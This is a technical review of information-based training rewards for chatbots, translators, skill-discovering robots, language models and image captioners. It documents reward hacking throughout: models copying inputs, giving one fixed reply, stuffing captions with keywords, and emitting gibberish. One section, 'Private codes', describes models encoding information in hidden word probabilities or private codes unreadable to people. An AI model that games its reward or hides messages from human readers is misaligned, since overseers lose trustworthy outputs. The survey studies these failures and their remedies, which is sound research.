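Architecture affects what training can reach. AIM's chatbot compressed the whole message into 100 numbers before writing a word, whereas a transformer has access to every word of the message as it writes. Policy gradient can only strengthen replies that turn up among the samples. A network that gives each correct next word a probability of 0.5 will copy a ten-word message about once in a thousand samples, so training will soon reinforce the copy. If the probability is 0.05, a full copy appears about once in ten trillion samples. Training could still get there gradually, since repeating a single distinctive word already raises the reward, but it would take longer.

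Recurrent networks can copy, however. The 2016 chatbot was recurrent but could also look back at individual words. *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017) used a similar network and found that it "merely learns to copy input data" if its training sentences are not first corrupted. That system learned by reconstructing sentences directly, not by trial and error, so the result shows that such a network can represent copying but not that policy gradient would find it.

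The rewards also differed. In the three-reply example, the reverse model scores the generic reply −31, the specific one −12 and the copy −2, so DialoGPT's reward ranks the copy first. Adding the forward log-probability, as Li and colleagues did in 2016, changes the scores to −41, −37 and −62 before any length correction, which ranks the copy last. AIM had a discriminator and a little likelihood training as safeguards. DialoGPT changed the architecture and removed the safeguards at the same time. Training both kinds of network on the same reward would separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test. The missing safeguards probably explain more, because with a strong enough forward term, copying is no longer the best solution for any network.

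### Parroting under learned metrics

Copying can also score well under a reward that was never meant to measure information. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, used neural networks that rate replies as rewards for Blenderbot, another transformer chatbot. They tried six rating methods on three sets of conversations, repeated each experiment ten times and examined the run with the highest score. In 13 of the 18 combinations, the chatbot gave the same reply to everything. In three it copied parts of the conversation, and in two it put copied words into a template.

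| Rating and conversations | Before training | Human replies | Plain copy | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR retrieval, DailyDialog | 0.440 | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.998 (copying) |
| USR retrieval, Empathetic Dialogues | 0.935 | 0.891 | 0.996 | 0.994 (copying) |
| USR combined, PersonaChat | 6.797 | 7.512 | 8.933 | 7.542 (copying) |
| USR combined, DailyDialog | 4.951 | 7.904 | 9.429 | 7.091 (template) |
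| ATT, PersonaChat | 0.0006 | 0.0024 | 0.0001 | 0.813 (fixed reply) |

The USR retrieval rating comes from a network trained to distinguish the real reply to a conversation from a randomly chosen one. The best possible network would rely on how much more probable the reply is after this conversation than in general, which is the pointwise mutual information. A reply that copies the message really does score well on that measure, so a more accurate network would still rate it highly. A reply that is the same for every message carries 0 bits about the message, and its high ratings come from errors in the networks.

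ATT learned to tell human replies from machine-written ones, and it is the only one of the six that gave copies low scores. But it scored a string of swear words and exclamation marks at 0.813, hundreds of times the average for human replies. Unlike a frozen discriminator, one that keeps learning, like AIM's, could lower its score for such a string after seeing it a few times.

These results also bear on DialoGPT. Under the combined rating on DailyDialog, a plain copy would have scored 9.429, but the best of ten runs scored only 7.091, with "i'm not sure if i'd like to" followed by copied words and a stock ending. So even a capable transformer does not always learn to copy when copying would score highest.

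### Round-trip translation

Translation has a natural version of the same reward. A system translates a sentence, a second system translates the result back, and the reward depends on how much of the original survives. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, rewarded a translation y of a sentence x with

α log p(y) + (1 − α) log p(x|y),

where p(y) comes from a fixed language model of the target language, and p(x|y) from the system that translates back. Both translation systems learn, so each is a co-trained listener for the other. *Zero-Shot Dual Machine Translation* (2018) uses the same formula with a single model for both directions.

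Xia and colleagues started with translation systems trained on 1.2 million pairs of English and French sentences. They trained these systems further on a mix of the pairs and single-language text, gradually removing the pairs. BLEU rose from 25.32 to 28.73 for English to French and from 22.27 to 27.50 for French to English. The French-to-English score was level with that of ordinary training on all 12 million available pairs.

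The round trip improved much more, with BLEU against the original rising from 28.28 to 48.94 for English sentences translated into French and back. Part of this gain must come from better translation back into English, but some French translations also became easier to reverse. Before training, the system turned "the majority of the growth" into "la plus grande partie de la croissance", which came back as "most of the growth". Afterwards it wrote "la majorité de la croissance", which came back as "the majority of growth". Both French versions are correct, but the reward is higher for the one closer to the English wording.

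The version closest to an English sentence is an unchanged copy of it. The language-model term penalizes copying because English is very improbable as French. But Xia and colleagues set the term's weight, α, to 0.005, so lowering a sentence's log-probability by 200 reduces the reward by only one point. Other parts of the set-up probably did more to prevent copying. Each language had its own list of 30,000 common words, so the English-to-French system had no way to write most English words. The system also started as a working translator, and training considered only its two most probable translations of each sentence.

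### Copies and codes that survive the round trip

Later systems often shared one vocabulary between languages. *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (2020) traces copying in such systems to the reconstruction objective, which doesn't constrain the intermediate sentence. Any one-to-one mapping between sentences satisfies the objective. With a shared vocabulary, copying is the easiest such mapping, and each copied sentence then becomes training data that reinforces copying.

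*The Impact of Syntactic and Semantic Proximity on Machine Translation with Back-Translation* (2024) points out that the original sentence could also be recovered if a system shuffled the target language and undid the shuffle when translating back. For example, a system could translate "it is raining" as "il neige" and "it is snowing" as "il pleut", and swap them again on the way back. Both are good French sentences, so a language-model term would not penalize the swap. Only a listener that has learned the swap would reward it, as when "56" and "carbon dioxide" changed places.

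Several remedies put a constraint on the middle sentence or on the input:

- Corrupting the input, for instance by dropping or reordering words, means that a copy no longer matches the clean sentence the system has to produce.
- A discriminator can check the language. Liu, Chronopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Copying Problem of Unsupervised NMT*, found that copying was common between distant languages, and reduced it by penalising intermediate translations in the wrong language.
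- A discriminator can check the style. *Transductive Learning for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2021), on rewriting sentences in another style, adds one because the reconstruction terms alone teach the model only to copy.

None of these shows that a translation is right. A language check stops copies but would accept the swapped weather reports.

Round-trip rewards can still work well when the starting model is good. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) took a model that already covered 200 languages, translated English sentences into six others and back, and rewarded overlap in characters and words with the original. With the smaller of two models, translations into all six languages gained 0.9 to 4.5 points on a 100-point scale of the same kind of overlap with human translations. To check that the intermediate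 translations weren't nonsense, they had separate language models score their fluency, which rose in five languages and fell slightly in Bhojpuri. They used a KL penalty but updated the reference model every 16 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far. By their description, the reward applied to the return translation, and the outward one changed only because the same model did both, which would weaken the incentive to copy.

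The results depended heavily on the choice of comparison measure. When Attia and Fikri replaced the overlap measure with BLEURT, a neural network that rates similarity of meaning, the BLEURT score rose quickly but the translations became much worse.

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran into copying again, even though their method did not translate the output back into the source language. They trained language models using ratings from a network that compares a translation directly with its source. The network gave unchanged source sentences a perfect score, and in some language pairs the models learned to repeat them. To catch omissions and additions, Liu and colleagues added a score for how closely the words of the two sentences match in meaning. But a copied word matches itself perfectly, so this score encouraged sentences that mixed two languages. They therefore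 masked words in the wrong language before scoring, and gave the lowest possible reward to any output that was still not in the requested language. They report that models trained with the full method translate better than the strongest earlier model of the same size.

### Withholding part of the input

A language check doesn't help when a question and its answer are in the same language. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the input into a known part and an unknown part, and the listener must reconstruct only the unknown part, using the known part and the output. This replaces mutual information with conditional mutual information.

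Their simplest example is adding two numbers, A and B. If each is a random digit from 0 to 9, together they carry 6.64 bits. The correct sum reveals 4.03 of those bits, while restating the question reveals all of them, so an ordinary listener's reward favours restating. If the listener already knows A, only the 3.32 bits in B are left to recover. The correct sum is enough to recover them, so restating has no advantage.

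Restating B would still earn as much reward as the correct answer if the listener could learn to read the output as B. DuPO makes this harder by giving the listener only the final answer and presenting it as the solution to the problem. If A is 3, B is 4 and the model answers "4", a listener that subtracts A from the answer gets 1 for B, and the model gets no reward. One of the real problems gives the radii of a triangle's circumscribed and inscribed circles, 13 and 6, and each of two reversed questions hides one radius. Across both questions, the model recovered the hidden radius 69.1% of the time from the correct answer, 468, and never from either of two wrong answers.

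Some numbers in a problem are unsuitable for hiding, so she and colleagues kept a reversed question only if exactly one of the sampled answers led back to the hidden number. Without this filter, average accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 5.4 for one with 4 billion. With it, the larger model's average on four mathematics competitions rose from 67.9% to 74.4%. In a separate comparison, training on this reward and training on the true answers both reached about 35% accuracy.

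She and colleagues introduced the split because most answers don't contain enough information to recover the question, not because their models were copying. In their translation experiments they hid nothing and scored the full round trip, as earlier work had done. They suggest that for creative writing the hidden part could be the theme, style or tone the user asked for, but they have not tried it. A story has no short final answer, so a model could earn that reward by stating the theme in the first sentence.

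## Training the generator and the listener together, from 2016

In *skill discovery*, the input is an arbitrary label that acquires a meaning as the generator and the listener train together. The messages, sentences and sums in the last section already had meanings before training. Roboticists use skill discovery to give a robot a range of behaviours without designing a reward for each one. The robot receives a random label z, acts, and gets a higher reward if a co-trained listener can identify the label from the robot's behaviour.

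### From labels to behaviours

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, turned the listener bound into the reward

r = log q(z|s₀, s₁) − log p(z),

where s₀ and s₁ are the first and last states of an attempt, p(z) is the probability of drawing the label, and q is the listener. The agent draws a label, acts until it chooses to stop, and collects the reward. The listener then moves its guess toward the label that the agent really had. With 30 equally likely labels, a listener that is certain of the right one gives a reward of log 30, or 3.4 nats, and one that can only guess gives zero.

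On a grid where random pushes often disturbed the agent, it learned to go to different small areas for different labels. Unlike the 2005 version of empowerment, the method lets the agent react to what happens on the way. In a noisy grid of four rooms, agents that reacted could reliably reach about 46 different states, compared with about 5 for agents that fixed their moves in advance.

When both sides were neural networks trained at once, the reward changed too fast for the agent to learn from it. Training failed until Gregor and colleagues alternated between holding the reward fixed while the agent learned and holding the agent fixed while the reward was updated. The agent also explored poorly. In a new place, the listener had no experience to draw on and usually guessed wrong, so the agent earned little reward and learned to stay away. A second algorithm replaced the labels with the agent's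 own actions, which the listener had to infer from the final observation. The listener could then learn from any attempt, even a random one. In a small grid with three pushable blocks, an agent trained this way could bring about some 1,200 different states.

In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) made the idea work on simulated robots with legs. Their method, DIAYN, has the listener guess the label at every step, which gives the robot much more feedback. It also keeps all labels equally likely. When the 2016 method learned which labels to draw, it drew the most distinctive ones more often, so only those got any practice and it soon used just a handful. DIAYN also rewards the robot for acting as randomly as it can while still letting the listener recognise the label.

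With no reward for moving, a two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in curves, though never in a straight line. When Eysenbach and colleagues later trained a robot on an actual task, it learned faster starting from its best skill than from scratch. A controller that chose among the ant's skills also learned to visit five waypoints in order, a task on which ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly.

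### Why small differences are enough

Suppose a robot bends its knee to 10 degrees for one label and 11 degrees for the other, and its sensor is accurate to a tenth of a degree. The listener will almost never misidentify the label, so the behaviour carries almost 1 bit. Walking to opposite ends of a field would also carry 1 bit but is much harder to learn.

Eysenbach and colleagues pointed out this problem themselves and used the reward for randomness to address it. If the robot's random movements shake the knee by several degrees, the listener can no longer detect a gap of one degree, so the two behaviours have to move further apart, but only far enough to stand out from the shaking.

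In later tests this was not far enough. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that DIAYN taught the ant only to strike different poses on the spot. They used pairs of continuous numbers as labels, while Eysenbach and colleagues had used separate categories, which may partly explain why the result differs from the one in 2018. Park and colleagues argue that mutual information stays the same under any reversible rescaling, so the objective has infinitely many best solutions and training settles on the easiest. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) makes the same criticism and cites three studies, including this one, that report such static skills. The poses are a plain example of stylistic fingerprinting, since they do nothing except identify the label.

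One remedy is to restrict the listener's input. If the input is only the robot's position, the listener cannot use poses to identify the instruction, so the robot has to travel. But someone has to choose the relevant measurements, and training then neglects every other kind of behaviour. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes a stricter version called DUSDi, which rewards information about a chosen variable and penalises information about the others.

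Park and colleagues replaced mutual information with a measure of distance. Their method, LSD, maximises

(φ(s₁) − φ(s₀)) · z, subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

The network φ places every state on a map. The label z is a direction on that map, and the robot's reward grows with the distance it travels in that direction. The constraint prevents the map from showing two states as farther apart than they are, so a small movement can't earn a large reward. The ant learned to run far from its starting point in almost every direction, and it covered more ground than with any of the other methods, including those whose listener received only position.

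But rewarding distance alone does not ensure that the robot behaves differently for each label. With the usual numerical codes for separate labels, it could go to the same distant place for every label and still earn a reward. Park and colleagues therefore used codes that average to zero across labels, so this strategy earns no reward. With 16 such labels, the ant learned five ways of moving about, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

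LSD also needs a meaningful distance between states, which pixel differences between camera images do not provide. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) instead measured distance by the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one state to the other. They compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, and only METRA taught a simulated quadruped and a simulated humanoid to move around using camera images alone. They had coloured the floor so that the robots could tell where they were.

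### Numbered strategies for a language model

Language models have a use for distinct behaviours as well. When a program can check answers, as with code or formal proofs, it is enough for one of several attempts to be right. But a model's attempts tend to resemble one another, and training on correctness can make them more alike. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, put a label such as "Strategy 3" in front of the question and rewarded the model for answers that depend on the label. For a question x, a strategy z and an answer made up of tokens yₜ, the reward is

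Σ log [ p(yₜ | x, z, earlier tokens) / p̄(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) ],

where p̄ is the token's probability averaged over all the strategies. There were five, few enough to calculate the average exactly. Because the question appears in both terms, restating it earns nothing unless only some strategies do so.

The model being trained supplies the probabilities, so it acts as its own co-trained listener. Shah and colleagues describe the reward as an estimate of the mutual information between strategy and answer, but the reward can be far larger than that. For example, if there are two strategies, and each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.9 under the chosen one and 0.1 under the other, each token earns log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. The total is 8.5 bits, although the choice between two strategies contains only 1 bit. This happens because p̄ weights all strategies equally at every token, even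 after earlier tokens have made the strategy obvious. It seems to have happened in practice too. The choice among five strategies contains at most 1.61 nats, but in one successful Qwen run the reward averaged 8.05 over the last 100 steps. The formula therefore favours features that run through the whole answer, and a layout or a language does this more easily than a single clever step.

### What the theorem assumes

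Shah and colleagues also prove that mutual information limits how much using different strategies can raise the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so that at least one of two attempts succeeds 75% of the time. If it had one strategy that worked 90% of the time and another that worked 10% of the time, its average would be the same, but trying each once would solve the problem 91% of the time.

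In general, let P be the original model's chance of at least one success in k attempts, P′ the chance with k strategies tried once each, and I the mutual information between strategy and answer for a given question. Then

1 − exp(−C₁η²I²) ≤ (P′ − P)/(1 − P) ≤ 1 − exp(−C₂I).

The middle expression is the share of the remaining failures that the strategies remove. C₁ depends on k, and C₂ depends on k and on the success rate of the best strategy.

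The proof requires that the strategies, averaged together, give the same answers with the same probabilities as the original model. It also requires that each strategy's success rate differ from the original model's by at least η times the distance between their answer distributions, with η above zero. A strategy that changes only the layout breaks this condition, because its answers look different but are right just as often. Setting η to zero would allow such strategies, but the guaranteed gain would then be zero too. Shah and colleagues defend the condition by saying they expect it to hold if the strategies differ "in more than just style". The theorem therefore assumes that the method avoids stylistic fingerprinting, so it can't show that the method does so.

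### Gains on two models and a loss on a third

The main test used GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, with 2,000 for training and 500 for evaluation. The R1 model in the table has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, then the percentage solved at least once in five attempts.

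| Training signal | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4, 86.0 | 77.0, 90.4 | 31.2, 70.4 |
| Correctness | 58.5, 89.8 | 84.2, 93.2 | 36.2, 75.6 |
| Correctness and information | 64.7, 93.0 | 78.0, 94.0 | 20.4, 60.6 |
| Information | 61.6, 91.2 | 75.2, 91.2 | 21.8, 62.0 |
| Information with a KL penalty | 55.0, 90.0 | 77.6, 92.8 | 30.2, 71.2 |

With the information term added to the correctness reward, Qwen solved 16 more of the 500 problems in five attempts than with correctness alone. Llama solved only four more, and did much worse on single attempts. Shah and colleagues report an average gain of about 3 percentage points for both models. The Llama gain comes from comparing one run with the average of two correctness-only runs, one of which ended up below the untrained model. They also left out runs that showed clear signs of collapse or little gain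 in the information reward. They tried four settings with the information term and reported results from three for Qwen and one for Llama.

Training on information alone, with no answer key, raised the five-attempt scores of both Qwen and Llama. These runs were unstable, and their scores come from the last saved version before training collapsed. The runs with a KL penalty match the theorem most closely, since their single-attempt scores stayed near those of the original models. Their five-attempt scores rose by 4.0 points for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 0.8 for R1.

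Without the penalty, R1 often repeated a word or phrase endlessly. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model is too small, or that it lost some of its variety when it learned from the larger one. The gains on arithmetic did not carry over to programming. On HumanEval, the information term did not improve Qwen's score, and Llama's five-attempt score fell from 72.6% before training to 68.3% after.

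### Different methods or different wording?

Shah and colleagues print two of Qwen's answers to the same question. In the question, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. Qwen has to find how much more laundry Raymond does than David. Both answers repeat the problem, then divide 400 by 4, divide 400 by 2 and subtract 100 from 200. Under strategy 1, Qwen writes a numbered list of sentences. Under strategy 3, it lists the given facts, uses headings for the steps and writes "4D = 400", where the use of a variable is the closest the answers come to a difference in method.

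Shah and colleagues acknowledge that differences between tokens tend to reflect "formatting or paraphrasing". In one Llama model, strategy 2 gave clean step-by-step solutions, strategy 3 told more of a story, and strategy 4 was long-winded. Strategy 1 was chaotic and was right 54.6% of the time, compared with 72% to 79% for the others. In another model, based on Qwen, the strategies included answering in Spanish, in Chinese and in programming syntax. These samples show that fingerprinting happened, but Shah and colleagues did not measure how much of the information came from style and how much from method. A difference in style is not always a fault, since some of the written principles in SAMI, a training method from 2024, ask for a particular style.

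Wording alone could raise the five-attempt score, because a model that lays out its work differently may make different mistakes. A change of layout could also affect whether the marking program found a correct answer, since the program looked inside answer tags and otherwise took the last word containing a digit.

Strategies did differ in substance in a smaller experiment. A tiny model received three digits and had to combine two of them with an arithmetic operator to make the third. Its whole answer was a digit, an operator and a digit, so strategies could differ only in the calculation they chose, not in style. Different strategies came to specialise in different operators, and at least one of five attempts was right 89.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% for training on correctness alone. The accuracy of single attempts fell from 79.3% to 39.0%. Training an equally capable starting model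 on correctness with a KL penalty and no information term was simpler and worked better, reaching between 92.7% and 94.4% in five attempts.

Shah and colleagues also tried to reward differences in meaning, much as LSD rewards distance. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and estimated the mutual information between those numbers and the strategy. The estimates were noisy because there were only 30 answers per question, and some of Qwen's strategies became incoherent or repetitive. The extra reward helped R1 only occasionally.

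### Private codes

Shah and colleagues found that a common cause of collapse in UpSkill runs was the model producing a different kind of gibberish for each strategy. In one Llama run, accuracy over the last 100 training steps was 1.0%, while the information reward averaged 6.35. The gibberish worked as a private code, because the model also acted as its own co-trained listener and could identify the strategy from it.

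The generator can also pass information to the listener through word probabilities that a reader never sees. Wang and Lee (2018), in *Learning to Encode Text as Human-Readable Summaries using Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a summariser without example summaries paired with their articles. The summariser wrote a short text, and a listener trained alongside it tried to reconstruct the original from that text. At each position, a summariser of this kind assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and then picks one. When Wang and Lee passed all those probabilities to the listener, the summariser learned to store information about the article in them, and it became hard to get a meaningful sentence from its output. For instance, giving "police" a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.62 could convey information to the listener without changing the word that a person reads.

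They fixed this by showing the listener only the chosen words. This closed the hidden channel, but the words themselves could still form a code. To discourage that, they added a discriminator that compared the summaries with real headlines, which did not need to come from the same articles. On news sentences, the system reached a ROUGE-1 score of 28.11. Taking the first eight words scored 21.86, and the same summariser trained on 3.8 million matching headlines scored 33.19. With 500,000 matching headlines added, the system reached 33.33.

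Models that begin with ordinary English can also move away from it as they adapt to each other, which researchers call *language drift*. In 2017, a team at Facebook trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. The chatbots moved away from human language when both were updated at once, so the team kept one fixed. In 2020, a team at DeepMind tested ways of adapting a language model to describe images so that a listener could pick them out, and found that reranking the model's own samples worked best with human listeners.

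Other researchers study invented codes for their own sake. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) had one network describe a photograph to another in ten symbols from an alphabet of 20. That allows about ten trillion messages for roughly a million photographs, so a great many codes were possible. When the researchers blanked out some symbols at random, the networks learned to repeat information, and the listener could often find the photograph from part of a message. The noise made the code more robust but did not reward the networks for making it readable to people.

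### A speaker that sends one message

Training two networks together can also fail to produce a code. In Capone (2026), *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, a speaker network sees a few examples of a rule for changing a coloured grid, such as rotating it and then swapping two colours. The speaker then sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32 to an executor network, which has to apply the rule to a new grid without seeing the examples. The symbols have no meaning at first, and the speaker learns only from how well the executor does.

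Capone tested the pair on three-step rules that were absent from training. When training mixed simple and complex rules from the start, the pair solved only 2.3% of the three-step rules, because the speaker sent nearly the same message whatever it saw. An executor that always receives the same message learns to ignore it, so the speaker gains nothing by changing it.

Teaching single operations first, then pairs, then triples raised the score to 15.8%. At the first stage a constant message does noticeably worse than an informative one, so the speaker never falls into the trap. Capone's other remedy was to reward information directly, which reached 15.0% without any staging. For each of the eight positions, the added term is

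H(average symbol distribution) − average H(symbol distribution for one set of examples).

This is the H(Y) − H(Y|X) form of mutual information, with the speaker's examples as X and the symbol as Y. With only 32 symbols in the alphabet, it can be calculated without a listener. Any code could satisfy this term, but the speaker was also rewarded when the executor succeeded, which favored encoding the rule.

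More varied messages alone did not help. A different reward roughly doubled the number of distinct messages for the 30 basic operations, but many operations still shared a message, and the pair solved only 1.9% of the new rules. Across 50 runs, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how often the message identified the rule.

In a small pilot with two copies of a Qwen model, staging did not prevent the collapse in any of four runs. With the information term, seven of the eight saved versions Capone evaluated had an informative code, and these solved 6% to 8% of the new rules, compared with 1.3% for a control. With a second set of operations, the speaker never collapsed, and none of the four explanations Capone tested predicted which sets were at risk of collapse.

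Capone also froze the speakers and trained new executors on their messages. The new executors learned to solve 11% to 12% of the new rules from the informative codes, and at most 3% from the collapsed ones. Executors that had not helped create an informative code could therefore still learn to use it, but a person would also have to learn it from scratch.

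## Captions that must identify their image, from 2018

The robots and speakers in the last section had to work out a code with a listener that was also learning. An image captioner usually starts out writing English, and its listener is usually a fixed network that already matches text with pictures. The captioner can't repeat its input, as DialoGPT did, because the input is a picture and the output is words, but it can still stuff its captions with keywords. Captioning research has the best measurements of that failure.

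### Picking the image out of a batch

Captioners trained on likelihood tend to describe different pictures in the same words. In *Show, Tell and Discriminate*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) describe a captioner that wrote "A vase with flowers sitting on a table" for two photographs, although one also showed lemons and the other showed an outdoor table. About half of the captions from such systems were exact copies of training captions.

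Their remedy was *self-retrieval*. A retrieval network compares each new caption with the image it describes and with other images in the same batch, called distractors. The captioner earns more when the caption fits its own image better than it fits the distractors. One version of the reward is the logarithm of

exp(s(c, v)/T) / Σ exp(s(c, v′)/T),

where s(c, v) is the network's score for how well caption c fits image v, the sum runs over every image in the batch, and T sets how much a difference in scores counts. The fraction is the probability that the listener gives to the true image when it has to choose one from the batch. With random distractors, the average reward is the InfoNCE bound on mutual information, apart from a constant. With 100 images that bound cannot exceed 6.6 bits, and a caption that already singles out its image has nothing more to gain.

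Liu and colleagues mainly used a simpler reward, under which the true image only has to outscore the highest-scoring wrong image by a set margin. They trained the retrieval network on human captions, froze it, and added its reward to CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and can exceed 100. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, training on CIDEr alone gave a CIDEr score of 112.7. Adding the margin reward raised it to 117.1, and adding the log-probability reward instead raised it to 114.5.

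With the margin reward, the true image also came first in 33.0% of searches, up from 27.5%. The same network supplied the reward and ran those searches, so some of that gain may come from the network's quirks, but this doesn't apply to the gain in CIDEr. With four times the weight on the retrieval reward, CIDEr fell back to 113.7.

### Which images to compare with

A hundred random photographs seldom include two vases of flowers, so "a vase with flowers" is usually enough to find the right one. If the distractors are similar to the target, the caption has to mention details such as the lemons. The reward then comes closer to mutual information conditional on the image's general subject.

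Distractors can also be too similar to the target. Liu and colleagues drew distractors from a pool of uncaptioned photographs, ranked by how well each fitted a human caption of the target. CIDEr reached 117.1 with distractors from ranks 100 to 1,000, but only 114.1 with the top 100 and 114.6 with no ranking. The top-ranked photographs often fitted the caption as well as the target did. A correct description of a long restaurant table with rattan chairs then loses reward because another photograph shows one too. The additional photographs seem to have helped only when the distractors were well chosen, since training without them also gave 114.6.

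*CapEnrich* (2022) assembled a harder test pool of similar images because the standard pools had become too easy for CLIP, a widely used network for matching images with text.

### Training on CLIP similarity alone

CLIP converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers. Its developers trained it on 400 million pairs from the web to make the lists similar for true pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones. This is contrastive training of the InfoNCE kind, so the scores of a perfectly trained CLIP would rise and fall with the pointwise mutual information between picture and text. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho and colleagues (2022) removed CIDEr from the reward and trained a captioner on

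2.5 × max(similarity of image and caption, 0).

The captioner was first trained on human captions by maximum likelihood, but the new reward did nothing to keep its output close to them. The table shows the results on COCO. The last column compares generated captions with longer human-written captions of another 1,000 images, which describe the background, the objects and how they relate.

| Reward | CIDEr | True image ranked first | CIDEr, detailed captions |
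|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 110.3 | 21.8% | 13.5 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9% | 12.8 |
| CLIP similarity | 11.2 | 42.5% | 13.9 |
| CLIP similarity and CIDEr | 124.6 | 24.4% | 13.0 |
| CLIP similarity and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8% | 19.3 |
| Human captions | n/a | 29.5% | n/a |

Captions from a model trained on CLIP similarity alone identified their images more often than human captions did, but they were barely English. One caption for a photograph of boats on a lake ended with "a mountain horizon horizon area horizon ear motion".

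CLIP tolerates this because it learned to match captions with images. Detecting that a caption mentions boats and a mountain is usually enough to find the right image, and word order rarely matters. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, note that several studies have found CLIP to treat text much like an unordered bag of words. An extra keyword can therefore raise a caption's score, while bad grammar lowers it only a little.

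Some of the surplus words aren't even keywords. The captions for some elephants near a tree and for a cyclist passing a train both ended with "motion stance ear stance". An ending shared by such different pictures can reveal little about which one the captioner saw. It more likely raises the score for many images at once because of a quirk in CLIP. The collapse therefore seems to combine keyword stuffing with the tendency of neural listeners to respond confidently to very odd sentences, which Andreas and Klein had warned about in 2016.

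CLIP also ran the image searches, so the 42.5% doesn't show that a person could find the right picture from these captions. Another of the study's measures counts how many words from people's descriptions of an aspect of the image, such as the background, appear in the caption in any order. The CLIP-trained captions scored 20.8 on this measure for backgrounds, compared with 13.1 for the CIDEr-trained ones, but a bare list of words could score well too.

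### Adding grammar to the reward

Cho and colleagues then added grammar to the reward. They damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, and trained a small network on top of CLIP's text encoder to tell the damaged captions from the originals. They trained the text encoder at the same time, on both this task and its original task of matching captions to images. The new reward was twice the CLIP reward plus the network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the caption was grammatical.

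This raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0 and removed most of the visible repetition. The true image still ranked first 35.8% of the time, more often than with human captions. Part of the remaining gap in CIDEr arises because the captions sometimes mention things that the human ones leave out, such as a blue sign on a street full of cyclists. This version scored highest against the detailed captions. Adding CIDEr to the reward also prevented the collapse, but lost most of the improvement in retrieval.

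People compared the repaired captions with those of the two ordinary models on 50 images. They preferred the repaired captions to the CIDEr-trained ones by 51.0% to 30.8%, and to the likelihood-trained ones by 49.0% to 41.8%, with the rest ties. The lead over the likelihood-trained captions was largest for attributes such as colour (57.2% to 36.8%) and almost disappeared for relations between objects (44.6% to 44.2%). The raters never saw captions from a model trained on CLIP similarity alone, so their votes support the repaired method as a whole but do not measure how much the grammar term improved the captions for human readers.

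### Training the listener on the captioner's mistakes

Moratelli and colleagues replaced the artificial errors with errors made by actual captioners. They trained two captioners, one on CLIP similarity and one on PAC-S, a version of CLIP's score adjusted on cleaner data, until both produced faulty captions. They then added these captions to the wrong answers, retrained CLIP, froze it again, and used it as the reward for a new captioner.

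| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 129.0 | 1.4 |
| CLIP similarity | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 5.1 |
| CLIP retrained on real mistakes | 81.4 | 2.6 |

The true image ranked first for 47.1% of the new captioner's captions and 25.7% of those from the captioner trained on CIDEr. Retraining CLIP on artificially damaged captions instead gave a CIDEr of only 41.2, and mixing artificial and real mistakes gave 60.4. Random damage probably doesn't reproduce the particular patterns that appear in captions when a captioner is trained to raise CLIP's score.

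The method isn't clearly better than using a separate grammar term. When Moratelli and colleagues used the same type of image features as the 2022 study, their captioner reached a CIDEr of 72.0, against 71.0 for the earlier method, and ranked the true image first 37.7% of the time, against 35.8%. But it also repeated words slightly more often.

Unlike a co-trained listener, this listener adapted to reject the captioner's recurring faults, much as a discriminator does. It adapted only once, however, so it would not have penalised any new exploit the captioner found afterwards.

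### Comparing images instead of scoring one

A captioner can also avoid collapse without a grammar term. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) used a frozen CLIP but rewarded the log-probability of the true image among 99 random distractors, as in the formula above. On COCO, the share of captions that identified their image among 100 rose from 74.2% to 84.8%, while CIDEr fell only from 108.6 to 105.4.

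Comparing the true image with others removes one way to inflate the reward. Suppose that adding "motion stance" to a caption raises its similarity to every image by 0.02. The reward based on similarity alone rises by 0.05, but the probability of the true image stays the same because the addition multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Extra keywords that fit only the true image would still raise the reward based on that probability, but by less as the probability approaches 1.

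Other differences may matter as much. Dessì and colleagues used a tenth of the 2024 study's learning rate, so each update changed the model less, and their captioner was already right about three times in four. But they also report that comparison worked better than plain similarity in their own tests, so it is probably part of the explanation.

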